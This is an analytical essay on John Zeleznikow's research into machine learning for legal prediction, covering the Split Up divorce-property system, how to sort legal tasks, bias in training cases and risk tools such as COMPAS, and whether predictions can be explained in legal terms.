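# John Zeleznikow on the limits, bias and explainability of machine learning in legal decisions

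## Which legal decisions machine learning can model

John Zeleznikow is an Australian researcher in artificial intelligence and law. His best-known system, Split Up, predicted in the 1990s how Australian judges would divide a couple's property after divorce. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Monash University and retrained in computer science in the mid-1980s. According to his profile at Victoria University in Melbourne, he held senior posts there, at La Trobe University and at the University of Edinburgh. By 2023 he was affiliated with the University of Granada and La Trobe's law school. His other systems include IKBALS, which advised on injured workers' compensation claims, and Family Winner, which divides items between separating spouses according to how much each spouse values them. In a review article, *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning to support making legal predictions*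 (2023), he draws on this work and a large literature by others to argue that machine learning can support legal decisions but should not make them. In his account, the decisions it can usefully support depend on how much the law leaves open and what past cases exist.

### Rules, cases and learned patterns

The earliest legal programs were rule-based systems, which use explicit rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows" rather than machine learning. One of the most influential encoded the British Nationality Act 1981 as a set of logical statements. A user could enter facts about a person and get an answer on citizenship, and the chain of rules applied served as the explanation. In his career memoir, *Reflections on My Journey in Using Information Technology to Support Legal Decision Making* (2019), Zeleznikow recalls being in awe of this program and believing that robots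 would one day replace judges. Conversations with the lawyer Dan Hunter and the American law professor Don Berman gradually changed his mind. Statutes are full of open-textured terms, which nobody can reduce to a rule and which take legal knowledge to apply.

Case-based systems, which find similar past cases and argue from them, were a response to this problem. HYPO, which the American researcher Kevin Ashley built, retrieved the precedents relevant to a new dispute and ranked them by how closely they matched. It then picked the best ones for each side and set out an argument, a reply and a rebuttal. The approach fits common law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, where courts are supposed to decide similar cases similarly. But it does not define what counts as similar, and Zeleznikow notes that this varies with one's viewpoint and the outcome one wants.

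Machine learning is a third approach, in which a program finds patterns in past examples, in law mostly decided cases, and applies them to new ones. Split Up used neural networks, which adjust numerical weights on their inputs until their outputs match the known results. They give no legal reasons for those outputs. Machine learning appealed to Zeleznikow partly because he had come to accept legal realism, the view that judges decide for a range of reasons that their written judgments do not reveal. If that is right, rules taken from judges or statutes will give an incomplete account of how judges decide, and a record of their decisions may be better evidence.

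### How the researchers built Split Up

In November 1991 Tony Graham, a Family Court judge in Melbourne, asked for a system that would model the property provisions of Australia's Family Law Act 1975. In *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system*, Zeleznikow and Stranieri (1997) report that they hesitated because the Act seemed to leave too much to discretion, meaning a decision-maker's legal freedom to choose among outcomes. They thought child welfare decisions could not be modelled at all, because neither parliament nor the courts had clearly defined the child's interests. Property decisions looked easier to model. A judge first works out which assets the court may distribute (the "common pool"), then decides what percentage each spouse receives, and then makes the order.

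The first of these steps suited rules. Renata Alexander, a legal aid lawyer with more than twenty years' experience, drew 51 diagrams of her own reasoning in thirteen one-hour sessions. Rules were less suited to setting the percentage, because the Act lists the relevant factors without indicating how to weigh or combine them, and different judges do reach different results on the same facts. A first version that relied on rules alone gave reasonably accurate answers but, in the developers' view, took no account of discretion.

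They therefore turned to the court's files. The Melbourne registry gave them access to 400 family law cases, but only 103 concerned property alone. Most of the others were unusable because they also involved custody or the welfare of children. Three raters read the 103 judgments and recorded values for 94 variables suggested by family law experts. The 1997 paper, written while the system was still changing, mentions two raters and 99 factors. The team also left out judgments that stopped the networks from learning, a choice relevant to the question of bias.

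This was very little data. Zeleznikow writes that, by the usual rules of thumb for neural networks, 94 variables call for many tens of thousands of cases. Many values were also missing, since childless marriages have no entries for variables about children. Stranieri, Zeleznikow and colleagues (1999), in *A hybrid rule–neural approach for the automation of legal reasoning*, list the difficulty of collecting enough past cases among the main obstacles to the method. To get round it, they worked with the experts to divide the percentage decision into 35 small arguments, each with only a few inputs, and arranged them in a hierarchy. They structured the arguments using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for how data support a claim. Neural networks handled twenty of the arguments and expert rules of thumb the other fifteen, which makes Split Up a hybrid system.

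The factors at the top of the hierarchy are the spouses' past contributions, their future needs and the wealth of the marriage. In one example, the husband has contributed much more than the wife, their future needs are similar and the marriage is of average wealth; the program awards him 65% of the property. The network for this last step had 13 possible outputs, each standing for a percentage. In cross-validation, where the developers repeatedly held back a fifth of the cases for testing, it was more than one output away from the judge's figure in 16% of cases and more than two away in 12%. That is a respectable result for a hundred-odd judgments, though with so small a sample, each percentage point represents only about one case.

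In Split Up, the experts chose the variables and built the hierarchy, and the networks learned only the weights. The system is good evidence that a small set of cases can yield usable weights once lawyers have structured the problem, but not that a program can find out for itself which facts matter. Legal realism, which inspired the method, also raises a problem for it. If a written judgment is in part a justification composed after the decision, it is likely to include the facts that suit that justification, and the raters could code only what the judges wrote down. The weights therefore describe how reported facts relate to outcomes, which may not be what led the judge to the decision.

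### Three axes for sorting legal tasks

In *Modeling the Evolution of Legal Discretion* (2007), Kannai, Schild and Zeleznikow turned this experience into a general scheme. They sort legal tasks along three independent axes, which together give eight octants. A task is bounded if all the relevant issues are known in advance, and otherwise unbounded. It is well-defined if its factors can be measured and combined in a known way, and otherwise undefined. The last axis runs from binary decisions, with two possible outcomes, to continuous ones, with a great many. They offer the scheme to help developers and do not claim that it is complete or exact. Surden's *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* likewise starts from the observation that legal outcomes are more determinate in some contexts than in others.

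Five tasks that Zeleznikow discusses show how the scheme works.

| Task | Issues known in advance? | Known way to combine them? | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age pension claim, Australia | Yes | Yes: an age of at least 67 and income below a threshold | Eligible or not |
| Criminal sentencing, England, 1980s and 1990s | Yes, from guidelines | No | A range of sentences |
| Refugee status, Australia | Largely | No | Granted or refused |
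| Division of marital property, Australia | Yes | No | 13 |
| Child residence after divorce, Australia | No | No | From 0 to 365 nights a year with each parent |

Zeleznikow does not place every task on every axis. The outcomes for pensions and sentencing, and the first two entries for refugee status, are inferred from his descriptions. The "no" on known issues for child residence comes from the 1997 paper's account of child welfare.

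Zeleznikow concludes that machine learning is most appropriate for tasks that are bounded, undefined and continuous, and that it can also be used for tasks that are bounded, undefined and binary. If a task is unbounded, nobody can list the variables to record. If it is well-defined, a developer can write down the rules, and users can then read them. In bounded, undefined tasks, the relevant variables are known but the way to combine them is not, so it has to be learned from past cases.

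The choice of system depends partly on whether the cases are landmark or commonplace. A landmark case changes how lawyers understand an area of law and works much like a rule, so a case-based system suits an undefined task with enough landmark cases. A commonplace case is uninformative alone, but many together show a pattern, and machine learning needs large numbers of them. Hunter, Zeleznikow's former co-author, also thought the choice of cases needed sorting out, and proposed a taxonomy of those suitable for learning systems. He judged that such systems had potential in law but that the ones built by then were problematic.

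In July 1996, the *Daily Telegraph* in London asked for a Split Up prediction on the divorce of Prince Charles and Princess Diana. Zeleznikow objected that the couple did not fall under Australian law, that nobody knew what they owned and that the marriage was not commonplace. He ran the program anyway, for the publicity. It treated Diana in effect as a single mother who had lost her job and suggested giving her 70%. The output included no warning that the training data did not cover such a case.

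Zeleznikow uses the third axis, which separates binary decisions from continuous ones, to argue about the consequences of error. In dividing property, a slightly wrong prediction gives one spouse a few percentage points less. A refugee tribunal can only accept or refuse, and Zeleznikow points out that an applicant whom it wrongly refuses may go home to be executed. He calls binary decisions "harder" for this reason. The argument is sound for his examples, but it confuses the number of outcomes with the stakes. The stakes can be trivial in a binary decision, such as a parking fine, and grave in a continuous one, such as where a child lives. A binary outcome also doesn't make prediction technically difficult, since choosing between two classes is a standard task for machine learning. The axis is therefore best read as a warning about consequences, which a developer would do better to ask about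 directly.

The other two axes are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. The 1997 paper called criminal law unbounded because lawyers have great freedom in the issues they raise in court, whereas the 2023 review treats English sentencing as bounded because guidelines named the relevant issues. Both can be true, so boundedness depends on how narrowly one defines the task. The figure of 13 outcomes for marital property equals the number of outputs in Split Up's main network, and it probably reflects how the developers grouped percentages more than any limit on what a judge may order.

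Zeleznikow's claim that rules cannot model an undefined task also needs qualifying. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) built a rule-based system, s(LAW), for school admissions in Madrid, where fixed criteria determine most points and each school may award a few at its discretion. The program checks the fixed criteria and lists the lawful options for the discretionary points, with justifications. It does not predict which option a school will choose. Rules can show where discretion begins and what it permits, but they do not model how a school weighs its options, and Zeleznikow is right on that narrower point. The researchers also observe that even procedures without discretion usually require someone to interpret the law first, so fewer tasks are well-defined than a pension example implies.

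*Modeling Judicial Discretion with Nuanced Permissions* (2024) describes a trend among European legislators of allowing automated decisions in public law only when the system is built on rules or explicit knowledge, and normally excluding discretionary cases even then. Such laws would not let a machine decide most of the tasks for which Zeleznikow thinks machine learning is most useful. His view is consistent with these laws because he recommends machine learning only as decision support, giving a prediction or advice to a person who still decides.

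### Legal data and medical data

Even within the favoured octant, Zeleznikow expects the data to limit machine learning. He uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's four levels of measurement. Nominal data are categories, such as which college someone attended. Ordinal data have a ranking, interval data have meaningful differences, and ratio data also have a true zero, as weight does. In *Online Dispute Resolution* (2022) he states that most legal data are nominal, by which he means free text, that most medical data are ratio data, and that medicine has far more data and cleaner data. The review adds that legal data are often imprecise and rest on value judgments. He concludes that machine learning in law is unlikely ever to rival its use in medicine.

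The premise about legal data is too strong. Split Up used ratio data, such as the length of the marriage, the number of dependants and the value of assets, and its ratings of contributions (from "much more" to "far less") are ordinal. Prison terms and damages are also ratio data. Free text has not yet been measured, so it is not nominal data in Stevens's sense. Split Up's networks took only binary inputs, and the obstacle was a shortage of cases rather than the level of measurement. Language models weaken this part of the argument further because they work on text directly.

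The premise about medicine is no stronger. Blood groups and diagnoses are nominal, cancer stages and pain scores are ordinal, and much of a patient's record is free-text notes and images. Zeleznikow offers no count to support "most". He cites Rajkomar and colleagues for the point that assembling a representative and diverse data set is a central challenge, but their article is about machine learning in medicine, which suggests that medicine has the same problem.

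Scarcity of data is a better argument, at least for some fields. Zeleznikow and Stranieri estimated that about 1,000 Australian family law cases a year went to judgment, compared with fewer than twenty in most other civil fields. Those judgments are also an unusual selection. Schmitz and Zeleznikow (2021), in *Intelligent Legal Tech to Empower Self-Represented Litigants*, quote an estimate that courts decide probably less than 2% of civil disputes in the United States, and there is no reason to assume that the rest, which end in settlement or dismissal, resemble them. But other fields have plenty of data, as Zeleznikow's own review shows. One group modelled the US Supreme Court using 7,700 cases and more than 68,000 votes by individual justices, and correctly identified about 70% of outcomes. Another used 16,024 disputes over internet domain names. American judges make millions of bail decisions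 a year.

Only the remark about value judgments holds up. In most legal prediction, the outcome is itself a judge's decision, and judges can change their minds about which facts count, whereas a tumour grows or shrinks whatever the doctor thinks of it.

### Plessy, Brown and changes in the law

Zeleznikow's example of this is racial segregation in American schools. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the US Supreme Court held that "separate but equal" facilities satisfied the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it held that segregated public schools violated the same guarantee. On Zeleznikow's reading, the Court did not overturn *Plessy* but used sociological evidence to show that segregated schools can never be equal.

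An endnote to this passage wrongly states that the Supreme Court cannot overrule its own decisions. The Court normally follows its precedents but can abandon them, as it did in 2022 when *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overruled *Roe v. Wade*. Zeleznikow has a point that *Brown* was cautious, because the opinion applied only to public education and rejected only the parts of *Plessy* that contradicted its finding. But no rule required the justices to limit the opinion in this way.

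The following thought experiment extends Zeleznikow's argument, as he does not ask what a machine learning model would have predicted in *Brown*. Suppose that in 1953 a developer had collected the decided cases on segregated education and coded the facts that courts had treated as important, such as buildings, curricula and teachers' qualifications. The cases would have shown a fairly clear pattern, in which courts upheld segregation when they found the facilities equal. Black students won in the Supreme Court in *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), where the state had provided no separate law school, and in *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), where the separate law school was inferior. In *Brown* the trial court in Kansas had found the schools substantially equal on all three counts, so the model would most likely have predicted a win for the school board.

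A subtler model might have done better. In *Sweatt*, the Court had already considered intangible factors such as a law school's reputation, and someone extrapolating from the run of victories since 1938 could have predicted the right winner. But there were only a handful of cases to learn from, and Chief Justice Earl Warren, who wrote the opinion in *Brown*, had no voting record because he had joined the Court only in October 1953 and had never been a judge before. The larger obstacle is that the Court asked a new question, what segregation itself does to children, which had hardly ever decided a case before.

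Commonplace cases, the only ones for which Zeleznikow recommends machine learning, depend on landmark cases such as *Brown*. Every routine ruling that had applied "separate but equal" to schools was sound training data until *Brown* was decided on 17 May 1954, and misleading afterwards. Accurate predictions of this kind can also do harm. A program that predicted in 1953 that Black families would probably lose would have summarised past rulings correctly, but it might have discouraged the lawsuit that changed the law.

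Law usually changes more slowly, but past cases can still become a poor guide to new ones. Zeleznikow reports a study of the European Court of Human Rights in which Medvedeva and colleagues predicted violations with an average accuracy of 75%, but only 58% to 68% when they used past cases to predict future ones. Split Up was trained on judgments from 1993, mostly by Melbourne judges. In 1997, Zeleznikow and Stranieri warned that attitudes might have changed since then and that judges elsewhere in Australia were more conservative. By 2003 the system needed revision because judges had begun to treat domestic abuse as a negative contribution to the marriage, maintenance payments between former spouses had returned, and pensions required separate treatment. The developers worked with lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid to change the arguments by hand rather than wait for enough new judgments to retrain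 the networks.

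## Bias in the cases a system learns from

Past cases can mislead a system even where the law has stayed the same, because the decisions themselves may be unfair. In his 2023 review, Zeleznikow adopts a distinction that Mehrabi and colleagues drew in 2021 between bias in the data and bias in the algorithm. Data are biased when the examples are unfair and the program reproduces that unfairness. If judges have undervalued housework, a network that learns from their judgments will undervalue it too. Bias in the algorithm comes from the program's design and can arise even when the examples are sound. A model built to make as few errors as possible overall may do well on most couples at the expense of an unusual minority.

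Zeleznikow holds that bias is "evident" in rule-based and case-based systems because they are transparent, while in machine learning it can enter unseen through the training cases. A lawyer could read a rule giving husbands a larger share and object to it, or check the precedents that a case-based system lists. In a neural network, the same preference would be spread over many numerical weights.

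He is right about what people can read, but reading a rule does not always reveal its effects. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rigid bail schedule in Harris County, Texas, that tied release to a defendant's ability to pay and kept many poor people in jail. A list of bail amounts looks even-handed, and measuring the harm requires records of who stayed in jail. Similarly, users of a case-based system see the cases it retrieved but not the ones missing from its library. Even when outsiders cannot read a trained model, however, they can test it by comparing its errors for different groups.

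### Choosing, cleaning and removing cases

Zeleznikow's remedy is to choose suitable cases, clean and transform them, remove misleading ones, and have people check the result. He uses Split Up as an example of each step.

The team left out cases in which the couple was also fighting over their children. Yet experts thought that child welfare strongly influenced property decisions, so the excluded cases may well have had different results. Zeleznikow notes that developers today can process far more cases, provided they can find them.

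For the second step, cleaning and transforming the data, the team relied on PhD students rather than lawyers. The students checked their agreement only informally and settled unclear variables by consensus. Extracting data from judgments in this way is error-prone. When Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, had third-year law students record custody outcomes from French appeal judgments, their agreement on what the lower court had decided was only moderate, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the appeal court's own decision was 0.89. Split Up's raters had a harder job because they also had to record things like each spouse's contribution to the home.

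Published accounts of the third step, removal, differ. In the account closest to the events, *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law* (2000), Stranieri and Zeleznikow report that many examples contradicted each other, with similar facts but different outcomes. Developers in other fields often attribute such contradictions to recording errors, but they expected some because judges may weigh the factors in their own way. They removed the examples that experts considered erroneous and conceded that this was "subjective". They could have kept them, since a small proportion of noisy examples does little harm to a network.

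In the 2023 review, Zeleznikow writes that the team rejected cases that stopped the networks from learning, led to no result or led to an unfair one. Family Court judges later told the researchers that the cases that had stopped the networks from learning came from a "rogue judge" who often contradicted other judges. The third step therefore included part of the fourth, human checking. In *Online Dispute Resolution*, he concludes from this that legal systems using machine learning should be hybrids and that removing bias takes human intervention.

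Removing a case because an expert thinks it was wrongly decided is different from removing it because a network failed to learn from it. The failure shows only that the case does not fit the pattern, which can happen for innocent reasons. Manchanda and colleagues modelled the decisions of 21 bail magistrates and found that between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases did not fit any good simple model. They then read the files for a sample of these cases, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, the economist Daniel Chen suggests a less innocent explanation. Decisions may be hard to predict because the facts do not strongly favour either side, which leaves more room for a judge's biases. Either explanation is a reason for developers to reread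 such cases before discarding them.

The judges' remark is useful confirmation because it came from outside the team and after the team had removed the judge's cases. But it shows only that this judge was unusual. Comparing judges with one another cannot expose a bias that most of them share. If most judges undervalued housework, a judge who valued it properly would look unusual, and removing that judge's cases would strengthen the bias.

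### What dropping a judge does to a prediction

In an invented example, four judges each decide five cases with nearly identical facts. Judges A, B and C always award the wife 60% of the property, and Judge D always awards her 40%. A model that averages past awards will give her 55% if the developer includes Judge D's cases and 60% if the developer leaves them out.

| Training cases | Predicted share for the wife | Error if A, B or C decides | Error if D decides |
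|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 55% | 5 points | 15 points |
| The 15 without Judge D | 60% | None | 20 points |

In 1997, Zeleznikow and Stranieri treated a 5% deviation from the judge's figure as minor and a 20% deviation as an error. By that standard, the model trained without Judge D's cases is exactly right for three wives in four and wrong for the fourth. If the property is worth $500,000, the fourth wife receives $100,000 less than the model predicted. If the developer also leaves Judge D's cases out of the test, the model will seem to make no errors. Keeping Judge D's cases has a drawback too, because the model then predicts 55%, which no judge in the example awards.

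Whether the removal reduces bias depends on what the prediction is for. If Judge D's reasons were bad, 60% may be the better figure for what the wife ought to receive. But it is an overconfident forecast while Judge D still hears cases. A wife whose husband offers her 52% would probably refuse if a program predicted 60%, but she might accept if she knew she had a one-in-four chance of getting 40%. Zeleznikow's 2022 paper presents Split Up as a way for people to learn, before they negotiate, what they could expect without a deal. A range of outcomes would be more useful to them than a single figure that leaves out Judge D's decisions.

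The removal is also hard to reconcile with legal realism, the theory behind the project. If judges' values help to decide cases, unusual judges are part of what the system was meant to model.

### How much depends on the judge

There is good evidence that real judges differ, though less neatly than A and D. Zeleznikow reports that Medvedeva and colleagues predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 65% using only the judges' surnames.

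Zambrano studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists relevant considerations without ranking them, much as Australian law does for marital property. He trained a separate model on the rulings of each of 13 presiding judges, and one pooled model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. He compared them on cases that the 13 had decided, using three standard learning methods. The single-judge model beat the pooled model for all 13 judges with one method, and for nine judges with each of the other two.

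The study's headline figures exaggerate the gap between single-judge and pooled models. The best single-judge model had an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the pooled model. But the two scores come from different learning methods, and the higher one was based on only 63 test rulings. When Zambrano reran the same method with a different mix of training examples, the pooled model did better on that judge's cases, by 88.59% to 86.54%.

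Factors other than the judge could also explain the results. Most of the 13 judges sat in a single city, so local families or local practice may account for part of the difference. Many cases also involved several children, each with a separate ruling. If siblings' rulings were split between the training and test data, the single-judge models had been trained on near-copies of their test cases, an advantage the pooled model lacked. The results are good evidence that outcomes vary with the judge or the court, but weaker evidence that the judge's personal outlook is the cause.

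The Texas study largely avoids the problem of location, because all 21 magistrates worked in the same county. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect facts missing from the records, but missing facts would also make each magistrate look less consistent. A litigant in such a court faces uncertainty about who will decide the case, and a system that leaves out this uncertainty gives false confidence.

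French law would not let a developer report this uncertainty judge by judge. Since 2019, it has prohibited reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. A service that told parents what to expect from a named judge would therefore be illegal there. Zambrano replaced judges' names with ordinary French words before linking judges to outcomes.

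### COMPAS and Pattern

Zeleznikow's evidence of harm from biased predictions comes mainly from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial program from Northpointe (now Equivant), scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from a questionnaire and criminal records. Several American jurisdictions use it, including Wisconsin, whose Supreme Court lets judges consider the scores if warnings accompany them. A 2012 New York State report gave it an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.71, meaning there was a 71% chance that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Police rearrested 53.8% of the people rated high-risk and 16.9% of those rated low-risk.

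That performance is ordinary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. An overall AUC does not show whether the errors fall more heavily on one group.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Zeleznikow reports a related criticism, that poverty, postal code and employment can act as proxies for race. He leaves out the reply from the program's developer, Northpointe, which argued that its scores meant the same thing for both groups because Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates.

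Both sides can be right, as another invented example shows. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group go on to reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in a second group. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend, so its warnings are equally reliable for both. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when groups reoffend at different rates, a model cannot in practice satisfy both standards of fairness at once.

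Zeleznikow's remedy of choosing and cleaning data does not resolve this conflict, since somebody still has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. It could narrow the gap where the difference between groups comes partly from how the data were produced. Risk tools usually learn from rearrests or convictions, which depend on policing as well as on offending. COMPAS is also imperfect evidence about machine learning, because attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is close to a simple weighted sum. Outsiders cannot inspect the formula because the company discloses little about it.

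The US Justice Department developed Pattern to assess the risk that federal prisoners will reoffend after release. According to Zeleznikow, the department stated in late 2021 that the tool overestimated how likely many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners were to reoffend or break probation rules. It also underestimated the risk that some prisoners of colour would return to violent crime. Lowering everyone's score would therefore correct some errors and worsen others. Zeleznikow gives no figures for the size of these disparities.

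### The comparison with human judges

Zeleznikow contrasts these examples with the legal scholar Harry Surden's argument that one should compare a system's bias with the bias of the process it would replace. Judges have biases too, and Chen collects evidence of them. In one study he cites, American asylum judges were two percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted the previous one asylum. A flawed program could still be fairer than the judges, and might expose patterns of injustice that nobody had noticed.

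Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison for bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model to predict which defendants would commit crimes if released, where "crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court. In simulations, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge.

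Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Released defendants with similar records are an unreliable guide, because a judge may have jailed someone for a reason missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. But because the court assigned cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random, many defendants whom a strict judge would jail had counterparts whom a lenient judge had released, and Kleinberg and colleagues could observe what those counterparts did. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to test a range of assumptions. The percentages are the upper end of what the simulations produced, and no court has achieved them.

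Another of their results supports Zeleznikow's instinct to filter out erratic decisions. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because it ignored some of their inconsistencies. But bail decisions can be checked against whether released defendants return to court, whereas no later event shows what share of the property a wife should have received. Outcome data could therefore never have proved the "rogue judge" wrong.

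Newer studies reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the advantage of machines look less general. Using the same New York data with weaker assumptions, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where they made those mistakes improved results, but replacing every decision had ambiguous effects. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, made more errors than judges did and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Angelova and colleagues (2025) identified a minority of judges who outperformed an algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. In the first randomised trial in a court, with 1,891 cases, giving judges the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations did not significantly change their error rates.

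Surden's test is the right one, but its result depends on the tool and the judges, so a developer has to run it for each system. It also leaves out that a shared program's bias can affect every judge's cases, not just those of one biased judge. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, consider the extreme case where every judge must follow the same predictor. Judges would then always agree, and the program's accuracy would rise to 100%, even if some of the decisions it had learned from were wrong.

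## Whether a prediction can be explained in legal terms

A program might predict judges' decisions well without giving a litigant any idea why they should expect to lose. People who ask for an explanation may want one of three things. The first is transparency, which means access to the program's code and training data. The second is a causal account of how the model got from the facts of a particular case to its answer. The third is a legal justification, which gives reasons in law for the outcome, such as a section of a statute and the facts that bring the case under it.

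Any of these can exist without the others. A developer could publish every weight in Split Up's networks, and a divorcing wife would still not know why she should expect 35% of the property. A complete account of what caused a prediction could show that the model relied on the judge's surname, which would not justify the prediction in law. A program can also give a sound legal justification for an answer it reached in some other way. Openness does not make a decision fair either. Zeleznikow co-wrote a submission to the royal commission on Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly told thousands of people they owed the government money. He and his co-authors warned that a "transparent, traceable decision will still deliver an unjust decision" if it applies an unjust law.

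His own argument for explanation is mainly about legal justification. He takes it from Atkinson and colleagues (2020), who hold that losing parties have a right to know why they lost, so that they can accept the decision or consider whether they have grounds for appeal. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, find a similar purpose in European law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the right to an explanation of automated decisions exists mainly so that people can contest them. According to Zeleznikow and Stranieri, though, Australian Family Court judges did not have to give reasons for their own decisions until 1990.

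The argument applies only partly to predictions, because nobody appeals against a prediction. A wife who consults Split Up before negotiating still needs reasons, to decide how far to trust the figure and to notice if she entered a fact wrongly. If a judge relied on the same figure, the argument would apply in full.

### How Split Up explains a 65% award

Neural networks produce predictions without reasons, so the developers used a separate argument structure to explain each prediction after the network made it. Toulmin's 1958 scheme divides an argument in any field into six parts. The parts for the husband who receives 65% are shown below.

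| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The husband is likely to receive 65% |
| Data | Gives the facts behind it | He has contributed much more, the spouses' future needs are similar, and the marriage is of average wealth |
| Warrant | Says why the claim follows from the data | Courts reward past contributions, and take future needs into account if they are significant |
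| Backing | Gives authority for the warrant | Section 79(4) of the Family Law Act and the case of *Noel v Noel* |
| Rebuttal | Names exceptions | Absent from Split Up |
| Modality | Says how strongly the claim holds | Absent as a separate part |

A wife who questions the 65% first sees the data. If she disputes that her husband contributed much more, the program shows the argument behind that item. Its data are that he made much larger direct and indirect contributions than she did and contributed about the same to homemaking, and its warrant treats the three kinds of contribution as equally important. If she accepts the facts but not the conclusion, she can ask for the warrant, and then for the backing.

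Some of this is a true causal account, because the data on the screen are the values that the program used. The warrant is not, because the program can give the same explanation whether a network, a set of rules or anything else produced the claim, as Zeleznikow and Stranieri point out. The warrant also doesn't justify the exact figure. The fact that courts reward past contributions is a reason to give the husband more than half, but not to give him 65% rather than 60% or 70%.

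Stranieri and Zeleznikow deal with this more candidly in a later version of the structure, which divides the warrant in two. The first part is the reason each fact is relevant, with citations to the statute and precedents. The second is the reason the inference is appropriate, and its backing is that the developers trained the network on 103 unreported cases with an established learning method. That is a fair reason to take the figure seriously, but it is statistical, and a judge could hardly put it in a judgment.

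The missing rebuttal is more important than its low position in the table suggests. In *Using Toulmin Argumentation to develop an Online Dispute Resolution Environment*, Zeleznikow (2005) calls rebuttal and modality important in legal disputes but says they were too difficult to program to be worth including. In the example, a rebuttal might be that the husband had gambled away the couple's savings. The wife's lawyer would raise this first, but Split Up can only give the wife more support for the claim she is questioning.

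### Eight lawyers and three marriages

The developers asked eight specialist family lawyers to analyse three invented marriages and compared their answers with Split Up's. Zeleznikow reports that in two of the cases the predictions were compatible and the explanations similar. In the third, paid staff did the housework. Four of the lawyers concluded that the spouses had contributed equally to the home, which matched Split Up's output. The other four thought this improbable and, despite the evidence, credited most of the homemaking to the spouse without a paid job.

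Three cases are too few to establish how good the explanations are, and lawyers had helped to construct the arguments, so some resemblance was to be expected. Elsewhere the developers admit that the program's conclusions were sometimes "quite at odds" with those of lawyers, probably because it had so few cases to learn from. The third marriage is still the most informative result. The explanation showed that the disagreement was about a single item, the contribution to the home, which a spouse could have disputed without understanding neural networks. But a program that gives one answer when specialists split four to four should indicate that they are divided, and the modality part of Toulmin's scheme would have made this possible.

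### Deciding first and justifying afterwards

Zeleznikow accepts the criticism that Split Up merely rationalises its answers, and he calls the method rationalisation himself. Once the developers were confident of an answer, they used Toulmin's theory to explain it, as he believes the Family Court's judges did. He writes that, according to much legal theory, judges make a decision and then justify it, instead of working up a tree of arguments. He had come to this view through legal realism. In his 2019 memoir, he criticises an older, rule-bound view of law for not distinguishing between arriving at a decision and justifying it.

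Zerilli and colleagues (2019) defend a similar position, which Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss. A judge's upbringing or mood may influence a decision without appearing in the judgment, and litigants contest the reasons the judge does give. Demanding that a program reveal its inner workings would then be a double standard.

Zeleznikow's 2005 paper cites the legal realist Karl Llewellyn for the idea that judges may turn to rules after reaching a decision, to make sure that it is just and legally correct. The comparison with Split Up fails because a judge who finds that the reasons do not support the decision can change it, whereas the warrant in Split Up has no effect on the network's figure.

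The objection is most serious where the program has learned something it should not have. If a network had learned from judges to undervalue housework, the warrant would still be that homemaking counts as much as other contributions, and the wife would have no reason to suspect the bias. Metikoš and van Domselaar give a harsher example, a system that profiles litigants by ethnicity while its explanation shows no bias. They call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects how the system works, rather than being merely plausible. Plausible reasons may be enough for a litigant to take part in a legal argument, but finding errors in the program requires faithful ones.

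Zeleznikow's defence therefore works only for someone deciding whether 65% is a fair share, who can weigh the legal reasons on their merits, wherever they came from. To check the program for hidden bias, a person should ignore those reasons and test its outputs.

### What a judge can do with a prediction

Bex and Prakken (2021) take a stricter view in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*. They argue that only the legal justification should matter to a judge, and that judges deciding individual cases should not use predictors that cannot provide one. Such programs may mislead judges and make them intellectually lazy.

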